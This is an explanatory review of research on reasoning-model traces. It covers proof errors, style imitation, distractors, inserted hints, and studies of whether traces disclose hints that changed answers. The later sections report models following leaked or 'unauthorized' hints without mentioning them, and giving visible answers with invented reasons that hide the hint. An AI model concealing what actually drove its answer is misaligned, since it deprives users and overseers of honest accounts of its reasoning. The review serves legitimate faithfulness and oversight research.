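A proof problem already states the conclusion, so a model can't earn credit by reaching it through luck. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten reasoning models 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each proof was completely correct. Pass rates ranged from 14% for o1 and the original R1 to 59.5% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The updated version of R1 passed on 37%, although 90.6% of its final answers were right in the first-answer study, which used different problems and scored only the answer.

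One problem asks for a proof of a standard theorem about circles. A and B are points on a circle with centre O, and C is another point on the circle, on the same side of the line AB as O. The task is to show that the angle ACB is half the angle AOB. OpenAI's o4-mini offered "a very quick proof", which runs as follows:

1. Draw the lines OA, OB and OC, which all have the same length.
2. Triangle OAC then has two equal angles, at A and C. Call each of them x.
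3. Triangle OBC likewise has two equal angles, at B and C. Call each of them y.
4. The angle ACB is therefore x + y.
5. The three angles around O add up to 360°, so (180° − 2x) + (180° − 2y) + AOB = 360°. This gives AOB = 2(x + y), which is twice ACB.

The proof is short, orderly and easy to follow, and the theorem is true. But step 4 holds only if O lies inside the angle ACB. Suppose AOB is 100° and C lies 40° beyond B around the circle, so that AOC is 140°. Then x is 20° and y is 70°. Their sum is 90°, but ACB is 50°, their difference. Step 5 also fails, because the three angles at O (140°, 40° and 100°) add up to 280°. A complete proof needs a separate argument for this case, and nothing in o4-mini's wording suggests that it is missing.

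Failures of this kind, where a proof overlooks a possible case, were fairly rare. The judge more often found unproved assumptions, vague arguments, missing parts, and steps that broke a logical or algebraic rule. Guo and colleagues also told three models to check each step of a draft and correct any errors. The pass rate rose from 21.0% to 24.5% for o4-mini, but fell slightly for the updated R1 and for Doubao-1.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. With 200 problems and one attempt at each, all of these changes could be noise.

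The pass rates depend heavily on the judge. OpenAI's o3 passed on 32.5% of problems with Gemini as the judge, 46.5% with the updated R1 and 63.5% with a newer Doubao model. All three judges ranked the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro highest, so the ranking at the top doesn't just reflect Gemini's bias toward its own proofs. Gemini's verdicts agreed closely with those of human checkers on a sample of 240 proofs, but it could be too strict. For example, it rejected a sound proof of the rule for divisibility by 11 because R1 had used standard facts about remainders without deriving them.

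These grades apply to the finished proofs, not to the traces before them. They show how flawed a fluent derivation can be, but not how often the traces contain the same flaws. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures shouldn't be used to estimate what current systems can prove.

### What a model learns from the style of a trace

Models can learn the look of a careful trace from examples. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) studied how much of the benefit of training on R1's traces comes from their style. They identified four recurring stages in successful traces: framing the problem, exploring approaches, verifying results and combining them. Phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check" often marked the transitions. They then told GPT-4o, which had no specialised reasoning training, to solve problems in this style, and kept only the traces that led to right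 answers.

Lippmann and Yang fine-tuned three ordinary models on about 18,000 of these imitations, and fine-tuned separate copies of the models on the same number of R1 traces. For comparison, they trained other copies on imitations altered to end in wrong answers, and others on questions and answers without traces. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
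|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| Imitations with wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| Imitations with right answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1's own traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

On mathematics, the weaker teacher's imitations gave the two smaller models 87% and 95% of the improvement that R1's traces produced, but gave Qwen2.5 only 54%. On GPQA-Diamond, they gave all three models between 56% and 60% of that improvement.

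Style alone may not have produced these gains. GPT-4o's traces also contained correct mathematics, and the experiment had no comparison with GPT-4o solutions written without the reflective style. The style instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.4% to 81.2%, so they probably changed how it solved problems as well as how it wrote. The same doubt applies to the imitations with wrong answers because, as Lippmann and Yang acknowledge, their reasoning is still correct up to the answer. A model could learn useful steps from them and ignore the wrong answer.

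Training examples also determine whether a model leaves out irrelevant calculations. iGSM's developers had taken such omissions as evidence that models plan which quantities they need. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its traces had no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% after the usual training. Since 38% of those problems had no unnecessary quantities to leave out, the model was including almost everything it could.

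They also changed the question while leaving the rest of the problem alone, and models with the usual training sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question required. At 20 operations, this affected only 3.7% of correctly answered problems, up from 0.4%, so the models usually adapted their traces to the new question.

### When reading the steps helps

The iGSM results support the view that readable steps let a reader find errors, even if a fluent trace is no guarantee. On the hardest problems, answers with valid traces were right 94% of the time, and those with invalid traces 32% of the time. Validity predicted right answers with an AUROC of 0.81 among these problems, which all have the same number of operations. This is a strong signal, but checking validity took a program that compared every step with the problem. Someone who looked only for undefined symbols and arithmetic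 errors would have missed about half of the invalid traces that accompanied right answers, and a fluent explanation may discourage people from looking further.

Reading the steps is most useful when the task requires more calculation than the model can do without writing it out. On short iGSM problems, a model can get the answer right while writing about something else, so the trace may contain no evidence of how it reached the answer. On long ones, accuracy collapses unless the trace contains relevant work. Larger models can probably solve harder problems without written steps, so the length at which these small models start to need them is weak evidence of where a frontier system would. Even when a model needs the trace, the derivation in it can be wrong, as Puduppully and colleagues point out, and a valid derivation may leave out what determined the answer.

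The reader must also be able to check each step independently. This is realistic for school mathematics, many proofs, and calculations from figures given in the question. It is much harder when a step depends on a fact the reader can't look up, or when part of the trace is garbled. What an invalid step implies also depends on the task. If the answer is a number, an invalid step is a reason to recalculate, since the number may still be right. In a proof, the written argument is what the user asked for, so a missing case is a defect however the model arrived at the argument.

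## How do noisy or similar-looking hints change the answer and the trace?

In practice, prompts often contain more than a question, such as a user's guess or a page on a related topic returned by a search tool. The train question can illustrate four kinds of added material. The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes, so it arrives at 12:15.

- A correct hint points towards the right answer: "The station board shows 12:15."
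- A wrong hint points towards a wrong one: "The station board shows 12:05."
- Random noise has nothing to do with the question, like a paragraph about volcanoes or a string of stray characters.
- A close distractor resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it: "The return train leaves at 4:20 and takes 2 hours and 50 minutes."

A distractor that closely resembles the relevant information can act as a wrong hint. For example, a model that adds the return journey's 2 hours and 50 minutes to 9:40 will answer 12:30, even though nobody suggested that time.

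Where the hint appears also matters. Some researchers put it in the prompt. *Unspoken Hints* (2025), for example, does this with correct and wrong hints to study whether models admit using them. Other researchers insert the hint into the trace, as though the model had written it.

### Random noise and close distractors in the prompt

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared random noise with close distractors on 11 datasets. Seven reasoning models answered each question with nothing added, with random documents, with random chat history, and with a close distractor, which the paper calls a "hard negative". The datasets test answering from supplied documents, reasoning, alignment (for example, whether answers show social bias), and using tools in simulated customer service.

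The random chats came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For the three document datasets, the researchers used misleading documents already in the benchmarks. For the others, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write text that looks relevant but doesn't help answer the question. A language model then checked that each distractor left the question and its answer unchanged, and that it didn't state or imply the right answer. This filtering removed 2.7% of the samples and left 2,766 questions. Neither check covered text that suggests a wrong answer, so some of the close distractors may be wrong hints.

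The paper reports that average scores fell by 8–64% with random documents, 16–29% with random chats and 30–81% with close distractors. Its use of the harmonic mean, a kind of average that very low scores pull down sharply, accounts for much of the largest drops. With close distractors, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average fell by 81%, largely because its score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's ordinary average fell by 45%. The table gives ordinary averages for all seven models, calculated from the paper's scores on the 11 datasets.

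| Model | Question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Close distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

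Close distractors hurt every model more than random material did, although for gpt-oss-120b the difference from random chats was only about one point. The gap varied by task. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 with the question alone, 81.0 with random documents and 33.0 with close distractors. On AIME 2025, it scored 87.7, 81.3 and 83.2 in the same three conditions. Three of the seven models did better on AIME with close distractors than with random documents, though R1 did far worse (41.4 against 69.8).

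A model may use a look-alike document instead of the one that contains the answer. This is probably less of a risk with competition problems, which already include all the information needed to solve them.

The scoring rules also make it hard to compare tasks. On datasets that normally use accuracy, Lee and colleagues report the chance that at least one of several attempts, typically eight, is right. If a distractor cut a model's chance of success from 60% to 30% per attempt, that score would fall only from 99.9% to 94.2%. The tool-use datasets instead require every attempt to succeed, which magnifies a loss. A distractor could therefore do more harm to someone who gets a single answer to a mathematics problem than these scores indicate.

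Lee and colleagues also claim that random text can make models misaligned, but they cite figures that their table lists under close distractors. On BBQ, a test of social bias, close distractors reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random material, neither model scored below 84. A test for signs of a survival instinct supports the claim better. Random chats reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on it from 84.4 to 53.7, while close distractors barely changed the score.

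### Longer traces and greater uncertainty

Lee and colleagues used a sentence encoder to sort pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar their meanings were. Accuracy fell and the average trace grew longer from the least similar group to the most similar. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra length isn't just a reaction to a longer prompt. The researchers suggest that models use tokens to work out whether similar text is relevant.

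They also conclude that reasoning for longer makes models less accurate when distractors are present. The grouping doesn't test this, because similarity could affect length and accuracy separately, just as question difficulty can. A proper test would compare long and short traces for the same question with the same distractor.

The model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its output, also rose steadily as the researchers added up to ten close distractors to a question. Part of this increase may come from output length, because they based the final score on the ten tokens with the highest entropy, and a longer output has more chances to contain extreme values.

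Lee and colleagues looked for signs of distraction in the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token feeds into the next one. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant figures added, such as a 46% probability that a cat and a dog have certain weights. The model put much more attention on the irrelevant tokens when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that the distractor caused the error, but the researchers acknowledge that a model also has to attend to a distractor to dismiss it.

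Distraction can also be visible in the trace. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that models trained to reason about images generally mention irrelevant parts of a scene more often than their base models do, and that the difference also appears among wrong answers. However, reasoning models write more, which gives them more chances to mention any part of a scene.

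Training gives somewhat more direct evidence that confusion in the trace causes errors. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised Qwen3-4B's harmonic average with close distractors from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4, and distracted traces became less common during this training.

### Altering a step in a correct trace

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested disturbances that appear partway through a trace, rather than distractors that are in the prompt from the start. They took correct traces from nine reasoning models and cut each one at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each cut they altered the trace in one of seven ways, then had the same model continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at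 least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when you put a 5 in front of it. When the researchers inserted a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution, the model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and added "Let me refocus." When they inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, it rejected the rule and returned to the equation.

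Models usually recovered from all seven alterations in mathematics, science and logic. Larger models recovered more often, and early alterations did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with some reasoning in between.

These results come from problems that every model had already solved. That probably explains why they look so much better than those of Wang and colleagues, whose models rarely recovered from the openings of their own failed responses. A planted error in a sound solution should be easier to reject than a bad approach to a problem that is hard for the model.

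Recovery often made the trace longer. The table shows the median and range of the change in length across the nine models, calculated from the paper's results. The figures exclude the inserted text.

| Alteration | Median change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Next step written by another model | +6% | −0.3% to +404% |
| Trace so far paraphrased | −37% | −62% to +331% |
| Random characters inserted | +18% | +6% to +502% |
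| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +53% to +665% |
| Wrong reasoning step | +16% | +9% to +390% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | +11% to +392% |
| Start of an unrelated trace | +35% | +21% to +441% |

Most of the upper limits come from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a Microsoft model. Its traces became about four to seven times as long after every alteration, including the harmless ones, so something other than the content of the alteration must explain the increase.

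For the other models, the Wikipedia paragraph added much more length than a wrong step or a false fact did, so the more misleading insertions didn't add the most length. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A model may be able to correct a false fact in a sentence or two, whereas a change of subject may lead it to start the problem again.

A language model classified each of the 20 sentences after an alteration as expressing doubt or not. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. Doubt increased after noise and errors, then returned to its usual level within about five sentences. It was slightly more common in traces that reached the right answer. Repeated use of "wait" can therefore be a response to an alteration in a trace that is still likely to end correctly.

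Paraphrasing, by contrast, halved the share of later sentences that expressed doubt, to 7.6%, and shortened the traces of seven of the nine models. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. Von Recum and colleagues infer that expressing doubt helps models recover. But paraphrasing rewrote the whole trace up to the point where it was cut, while the other alterations changed only one step. An ordinary instruction-tuned model wrote the paraphrases, so the reasoning model may have continued in a style that involves less checking of every kind.

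The researchers tested the role of doubt more directly by adding "Wait" after each alteration in the logic problems. At the earliest cut, when the alteration was the start of an unrelated trace, this raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points. The gain was 3.0 points for a paraphrase and about one point for a wrong step or a false fact. The word seems to help a model return to the question after its trace has moved to another subject. The smaller gains are harder to interpret because most models were already recovering from those alterations and had little room to improve.

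### Correct hints that don't help

If models can reject a planted error, we might expect them to accept a planted solution. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested this on AIME 2024 problems with DeepScaleR and two models distilled from R1. They split each trace wherever the model wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively". At each break they inserted the full correct solution, starting with "Alternatively" so it would sound like the model's own idea, and let the model continue.

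The models often kept writing, questioned the solution or abandoned it. On one problem, none of them confidently reached the right answer even when they had the solution. One eventually accepted the correct answer, 315, nearly 3,000 tokens later, writing that it might be right "given the time I have". The researchers saw only two cases in which a model began to accept the solution consistently after a certain point in its trace.

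Checking an inserted solution is reasonable, because the model can't know that it came from an answer key, and a model that accepted it at once might accept a wrong one just as readily. The model fails when it checks a correct solution and then gives a different answer. This is most likely on problems where it can't follow the solution well enough to verify it. The work is preliminary, and the paper gives no overall rate of rejection, so we can't tell how common this failure is.

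A model can also solve a problem with a short hint and fail with a longer one. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave ordinary instruction-tuned models increasingly long portions of a reasoning trace. The hints let them solve many problems they had failed without help, but only 25% to 32% of problems stayed solved as the hint grew longer.

The paper suggests that the extra steps can act as distractors, but chance could produce some of the same pattern. If a model has a steady 90% chance of solving a problem and tries it once at each of ten hint lengths, it will succeed at all ten only 35% of the time.

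Models can also write hints for themselves. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), Igitkhanian and Arakelyan tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic questions. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers gave it its reasoning and the right answer, and asked it to write a hint of one to three sentences that didn't reveal the answer. The model then retried the question with the hint but not the answer.

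Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. For a model that starts at 70%, that would mean correcting about one error in seven. Telling the model that its answer was wrong and asking again, without a hint, raised accuracy by 2.45 points on the combinations tested, so the hints may have added only about two points. Both gains are inflated because models retried only the questions they had answered wrong, so accuracy could not fall. On yes-or-no questions, telling a model that it was wrong also reveals the answer.

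Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. This comparison uses one average per combination of model and dataset, so the pattern might arise because weak models on hard datasets both write rambling hints and fail to improve. To address this, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan read 100 examples of similar difficulty. The long hints were mostly noisy and unsuccessful, with repeated fragments, stray instructions or invented continuations of the problem. Short, specific hints led to correct answers.

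A reader could perhaps distrust a hint for rambling, but couldn't tell from its topic words whether it was useful. Phrases such as "total cost" and "model reasoning" were about equally common in hints that worked and hints that didn't.

### Comparing noise and similar text directly

*Lost in the Noise* compares random and similar material in the prompt but doesn't measure tone. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) make a more tightly controlled comparison inside the trace in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, each time replacing the model's trace with another text of the same length and forcing an immediate answer. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with having no trace.

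| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Random tokens made little difference, while a well-formed trace from a different question could do serious harm. That trace is similar in form but not in meaning, so it isn't a close distractor in the sense used here. It may also act as a wrong hint, because if it ends with option C, a model that has to answer immediately may copy the letter.

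Ballon and colleagues also tested wrong reasoning about the right question. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. With the first 20% of the trace, the second model answered 20.8% to 34.1% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly when it had to respond at once, not far from the 25% expected from guessing. When it could continue reasoning first, it got 42.9% to 68.1% right. With 80% of the trace, it got 16.4% to 24.6% right at once and 25.5% to 50.3% after further reasoning. Further reasoning helped in both cases, but less after the longer wrong start. Some of that decline may be because questions that the first model still gets wrong late in its trace are likely to be harder.

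Zhang and Guo (2026) found in *AgentDiff* that rewording a question without changing its meaning altered the final answer more often than reordering it, reformatting it or adding an irrelevant sentence. The gap was 19.7 percentage points overall and 11.1 for models outside the Qwen family. A small language model wrote the rewordings, and some may have changed the question's meaning despite a check. In a follow-up with one more model, rewording left the first action the same but made later steps diverge.

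Fluency has received less attention than length or doubt. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) measures something similar, which is how predictable each token is to the base model behind the traces. The median corresponds to a typical token probability of about 68% in traces with inserted hints and 75% in traces that the same method produced without hints. Points of high entropy were about four times as frequent in the hinted traces. A hint can therefore make a trace less predictable, although the hinted problems were probably harder too, and readers may not notice a difference this small.

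No published experiment appears to add both noise and semantically similar hints to the same questions and record accuracy, length and tone together. Von Recum and colleagues come closest, since they measure all three and compare noise with plausible errors. But they alter steps in a trace that was already leading to the right answer, rather than giving the model a hint before it starts.

Across separate studies, similar-looking material seems to reduce accuracy more than random noise does, particularly when the model has to find its answer in supplied text or has no chance to keep reasoning. The evidence on length is less consistent. Traces grew longer as a distractor in the prompt became more similar to the question, but an unrelated paragraph inserted mid-trace added far more length than a plausible error did. A reader might therefore take an unusually long trace as a sign of some disturbance,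 but couldn't tell from its length which kind.

Tone is the least certain of the three. Models express doubt when something foreign interrupts their reasoning, but none of these studies measures doubt when a close distractor or a wrong hint is in the prompt from the start. A model that accepts such a hint as part of the question may not notice any interruption, and could write a calm trace that leads to the wrong answer.

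## Does the trace reveal that a hint decided the answer?

A trace might mention a hint even if its tone gives no sign of one. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask each question twice, once with a hint and once without.

### The paired hint test

The model first answers a multiple-choice question as it stands. It then answers the same question with a hint that points to a different option. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the researchers treat the hint as the cause and check whether the trace mentions it:

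Mention rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and a hint changes 150 of its answers to the hinted option. If 60 of the traces for those 150 answers mention the hint, the mention rate is 40%. The other 350 questions don't count, because the hint didn't change the answer.

The test measures one kind of faithfulness without access to the model's internal workings. But a single switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it, since a model may answer the same question differently on two runs, and some of those changes will match the hint by chance. The test counts these traces as omissions even though there was no influence to disclose. If 30 of the 150 switches happened by chance, the hint's influence would be disclosed in 60 of the remaining 120, or 50%.

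Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the paper from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints took six forms:

- someone's opinion, such as a Stanford professor's
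- an earlier answer attributed to the model itself
- a symbol that marked the desired answer in a series of example questions
- an answer in the question's metadata
- code from an automated grader that contained the answer
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the traces for references to the hint. When the models appeared to rely on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. According to the summary, these tasks were simpler than many real ones, because a model could copy the hinted answer without any written reasoning. These low rates may not carry over to problems that a model can only solve by writing out the steps.

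### How the form of the hint matters

A model is more likely to mention a hint when it has to work out the answer from it. *Unspoken Hints* tested this with 100 problems from each of four datasets, including GSM-Hard (harder school arithmetic problems) and UniADILR (logic problems). Some hints gave the answer itself, while others gave only an arithmetic expression that produced it, such as 12 × 20 + 5 for 245. The researchers attributed hints either to a professor or to a leak. The leaked hints appeared as a line of "restricted data" with a reminder to delete it before prompting the model.

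The table shows how often responses mentioned a correct hint, according to GPT-4o-mini. The logic problems have no numerical answers, so they had no expression hints.

| Model and dataset | Professor, bare answer | Professor, two operations | Professor, four operations | Leak, bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME | 4% | 14% | 13% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | 0% | 26% | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 0% | 7% | 15% | 0% |
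| GPT-4o, UniADILR | 17% | – | – | 1% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, AIME | 0% | 78% | 76% | 6% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, GSM-Hard | 11% | 92% | 89% | 1% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, MATH-500 | 2% | 87% | 86% | 2% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, UniADILR | 35% | – | – | 2% |

Both models mentioned expressions more often than bare answers, but the difference was much larger for Gemini. One likely reason is that a model has to evaluate an expression to use it, and the calculation then appears in the trace. A model can copy a bare answer without writing anything about it.

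These rates cover every response in the required format, including those in which the model didn't use the hint, so a low rate doesn't by itself show hidden reliance. Gemini got 92% of MATH-500 problems right without a hint, so it rarely needed one. GPT-4o's AIME results are harder to explain this way, because the leaked answer raised its accuracy from 18% to 71% but only 3% of its responses mentioned the leak. This suggests that in about half of its responses, the leak determined the answer but wasn't mentioned.

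A mention doesn't prove reliance either. GPT-4o mentioned an expression with two operations more often than the professor's bare answer, but seems to have benefited from it less. On AIME, the expression raised its accuracy only to 26%, while the bare answer raised it to 48%.

The two framings differed most on the logic problems. The leak raised accuracy more than the professor's opinion did (to 69% against 54% for GPT-4o, and to 87% against 77% for Gemini), but the models hardly ever mentioned the leak. *Unspoken Hints* suggests that training on human feedback encourages models to please an authority and to keep quiet about privileged information, but it doesn't test this explanation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash are ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

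### Twelve open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is a broader replication on 12 open reasoning models, whose traces anyone can read. The models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, with versions of Chen and colleagues' six hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The average share of answers that moved to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

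Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the traces for the 10,276 switches that followed text hints and classified 69.7% of them as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained little of this variation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young gives three possible reasons. His hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have changed, and the judges may have applied different criteria.

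There is good evidence that the choice of judge affects how often traces are counted as acknowledging the hint. Young also used a cheaper method, which counted any trace containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The table compares the two methods on the same answers.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
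| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Automated grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young reports 74.4% when only the key phrases count.

The difference comes largely from how each method defines acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer, while key-phrase matching could count a trace that named the professor but argued for the option on other grounds. A user might accept such a trace as evidence that the prompt contained a professor's opinion, but should not accept it as an explanation of why the model chose the option.

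The relative rankings in Young's table change between the two methods, although he says they remain stable. The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate with Claude Sonnet 4 and the highest with the other method, and Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh among the models to first. These changes weaken Young's suggestion that models are less willing to acknowledge social pressure than rule-breaking. They also make it hard to interpret the contrast with *Unspoken Hints*, where models mentioned leaked answers least, whereas in Young's study they usually acknowledged answers from unauthorized access. Young's wording may have contributed to this difference, since his hint included an explicit instruction to use the information.

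### Whether the test still works on newer models

Anthropic came to doubt the test was still useful. In the system card (a report on a model's safety and abilities) for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, it wrote that the model used such hints much less than earlier models and in some settings "essentially not at all". If a model never switches to the hinted option, there are no traces to check. By September, in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness.

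A 2026 retest found evidence against this. It used the same six kinds of hint on ten Claude models and twenty others, and every model still followed some of them. Newer Claude models did so less often than older ones, especially when the hint was wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user's wrong opinion had almost no effect, but the symbol in the example questions still worked on 24% of eligible questions, and the leaked grading code had the largest effect. The test therefore still produces cases to study, although a hint that worked on one generation of models may fail on the next.

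All thirty models scored higher on faithfulness when the hint they followed was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This is partly because the test can only use a correct hint on a question that the model first got wrong. If the model then solves the question unaided on its second attempt, its trace has no hint use to report, but the test still counts this as an omission. When the retest excluded questions that a model sometimes solved without help, the gap fell to 19 points. A wrong hint may also conflict with the model's own working and give it more reason to comment. On MATH-500, Gemini 2 Flash mentioned the professor's bare answer in 48% of responses when that answer was wrong and 2% when it was right.

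The results for correct hints come from few questions. Many of the newest models also show only a summary of their trace, which may leave out a hint that the full trace mentions. When the retest used a recent judge, Claude Opus 4.8, it found R1's traces far more faithful than the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. With an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, the result was close to 39%. Differences between mention rates from different years may therefore partly reflect changes in the judges.

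### Are traces that omit the hint longer?

Young also cites Chen and colleagues' finding that traces which left out the hint were longer than those which mentioned it. If this holds generally, a reader who takes length as a sign of openness will tend to trust the traces that leave out the hint.

The open models give little support for the idea that longer traces go with unacknowledged hints. OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and had the third-lowest rate of acknowledging hints. But Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, and its traces were among the shortest, with a median of 993 tokens. This compares models rather than individual traces, so it doesn't show whether a given model writes more when it doesn't acknowledge a hint.

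A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares the lengths of the traces. The median was 4,348 tokens when neither the trace nor the visible answer contained words related to the hint, 4,276 when only the trace did, and 4,832 when both did. Traces that omitted the hint were therefore about as long as the rest, or slightly shorter. These medians pool different models and questions, which could hide a difference within one model, but they don't suggest that length would help a reader detect an omission.

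### The trace and the visible answer

A user who sees only the answer is less likely to notice the hint. In the same follow-up, Young took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a wrong hint and searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions hint | Answer omits hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

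The trace mentioned the hint in 9,222 of the 10,506 cases. In 5,820 cases the trace mentioned it but the answer did not, which is 63% of the cases where the trace mentioned it and 55.4% of all cases, the figure in the table. Models differed greatly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the trace but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

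Short answers may explain much of this omission. The prompt asked the models to select exactly one option, and among those with the largest gaps, the most common visible answer was a single letter, with no explanation. The keyword search may also exaggerate the gap, because its list includes ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent". A trace of several thousand tokens is more likely than a brief answer to contain one of these words by chance.

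Invented reasons are more worrying than short answers. In one question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, the hint pointed to the claim that mineral deposits are less likely to form on their catheters. R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. Its visible answer supported the hinted option with a reason that was not in the trace, that diabetes makes urine more dilute and so reduces the minerals in it. A user who read only the answer would see a fluent medical argument and no sign of the hint. Young found cases like this by reading more than 60 responses and doesn't report how common they are.

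### How a hint can change reasoning without a mention

A trace can leave out the hint and still look like a reasonable argument for the hinted option. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They asked it each MMLU question 100 times with a hint that gave a professor's wrong answer and 100 times without the hint. They kept 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the professor.

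They then tested how much of the hint's effect had passed into the text:

1. They cut the trace after one of its sentences.
2. They placed the text up to that point after the original question, with no hint in the prompt.
3. They had the model continue from there 100 times and recorded how often it gave the hinted answer.
4. They repeated this for every sentence in the trace.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace, even though the hint had been removed. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and argue that the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact the model recalls, how it presents the evidence and whether it goes back over a step. An online essay, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, adds that this reasoning can sound plausible and be hard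 to detect by looking for gaps in the logic.

The experiment shows that the text carried some of the hint's influence. It is weaker evidence that the hint affected every step, because each chosen trace already ended in the hinted answer. Including more of a trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably also make that answer more likely. Repeating the experiment with such traces would show whether hinted reasoning develops differently.

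Macar and colleagues also found that, across all their traces, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. They take this as a sign that the model backtracked less, although shorter traces could account for some of the drop. Either way, a wrong hint can make a trace sound more settled. By contrast, when researchers insert an error or irrelevant text partway through a trace, bursts of doubt follow.

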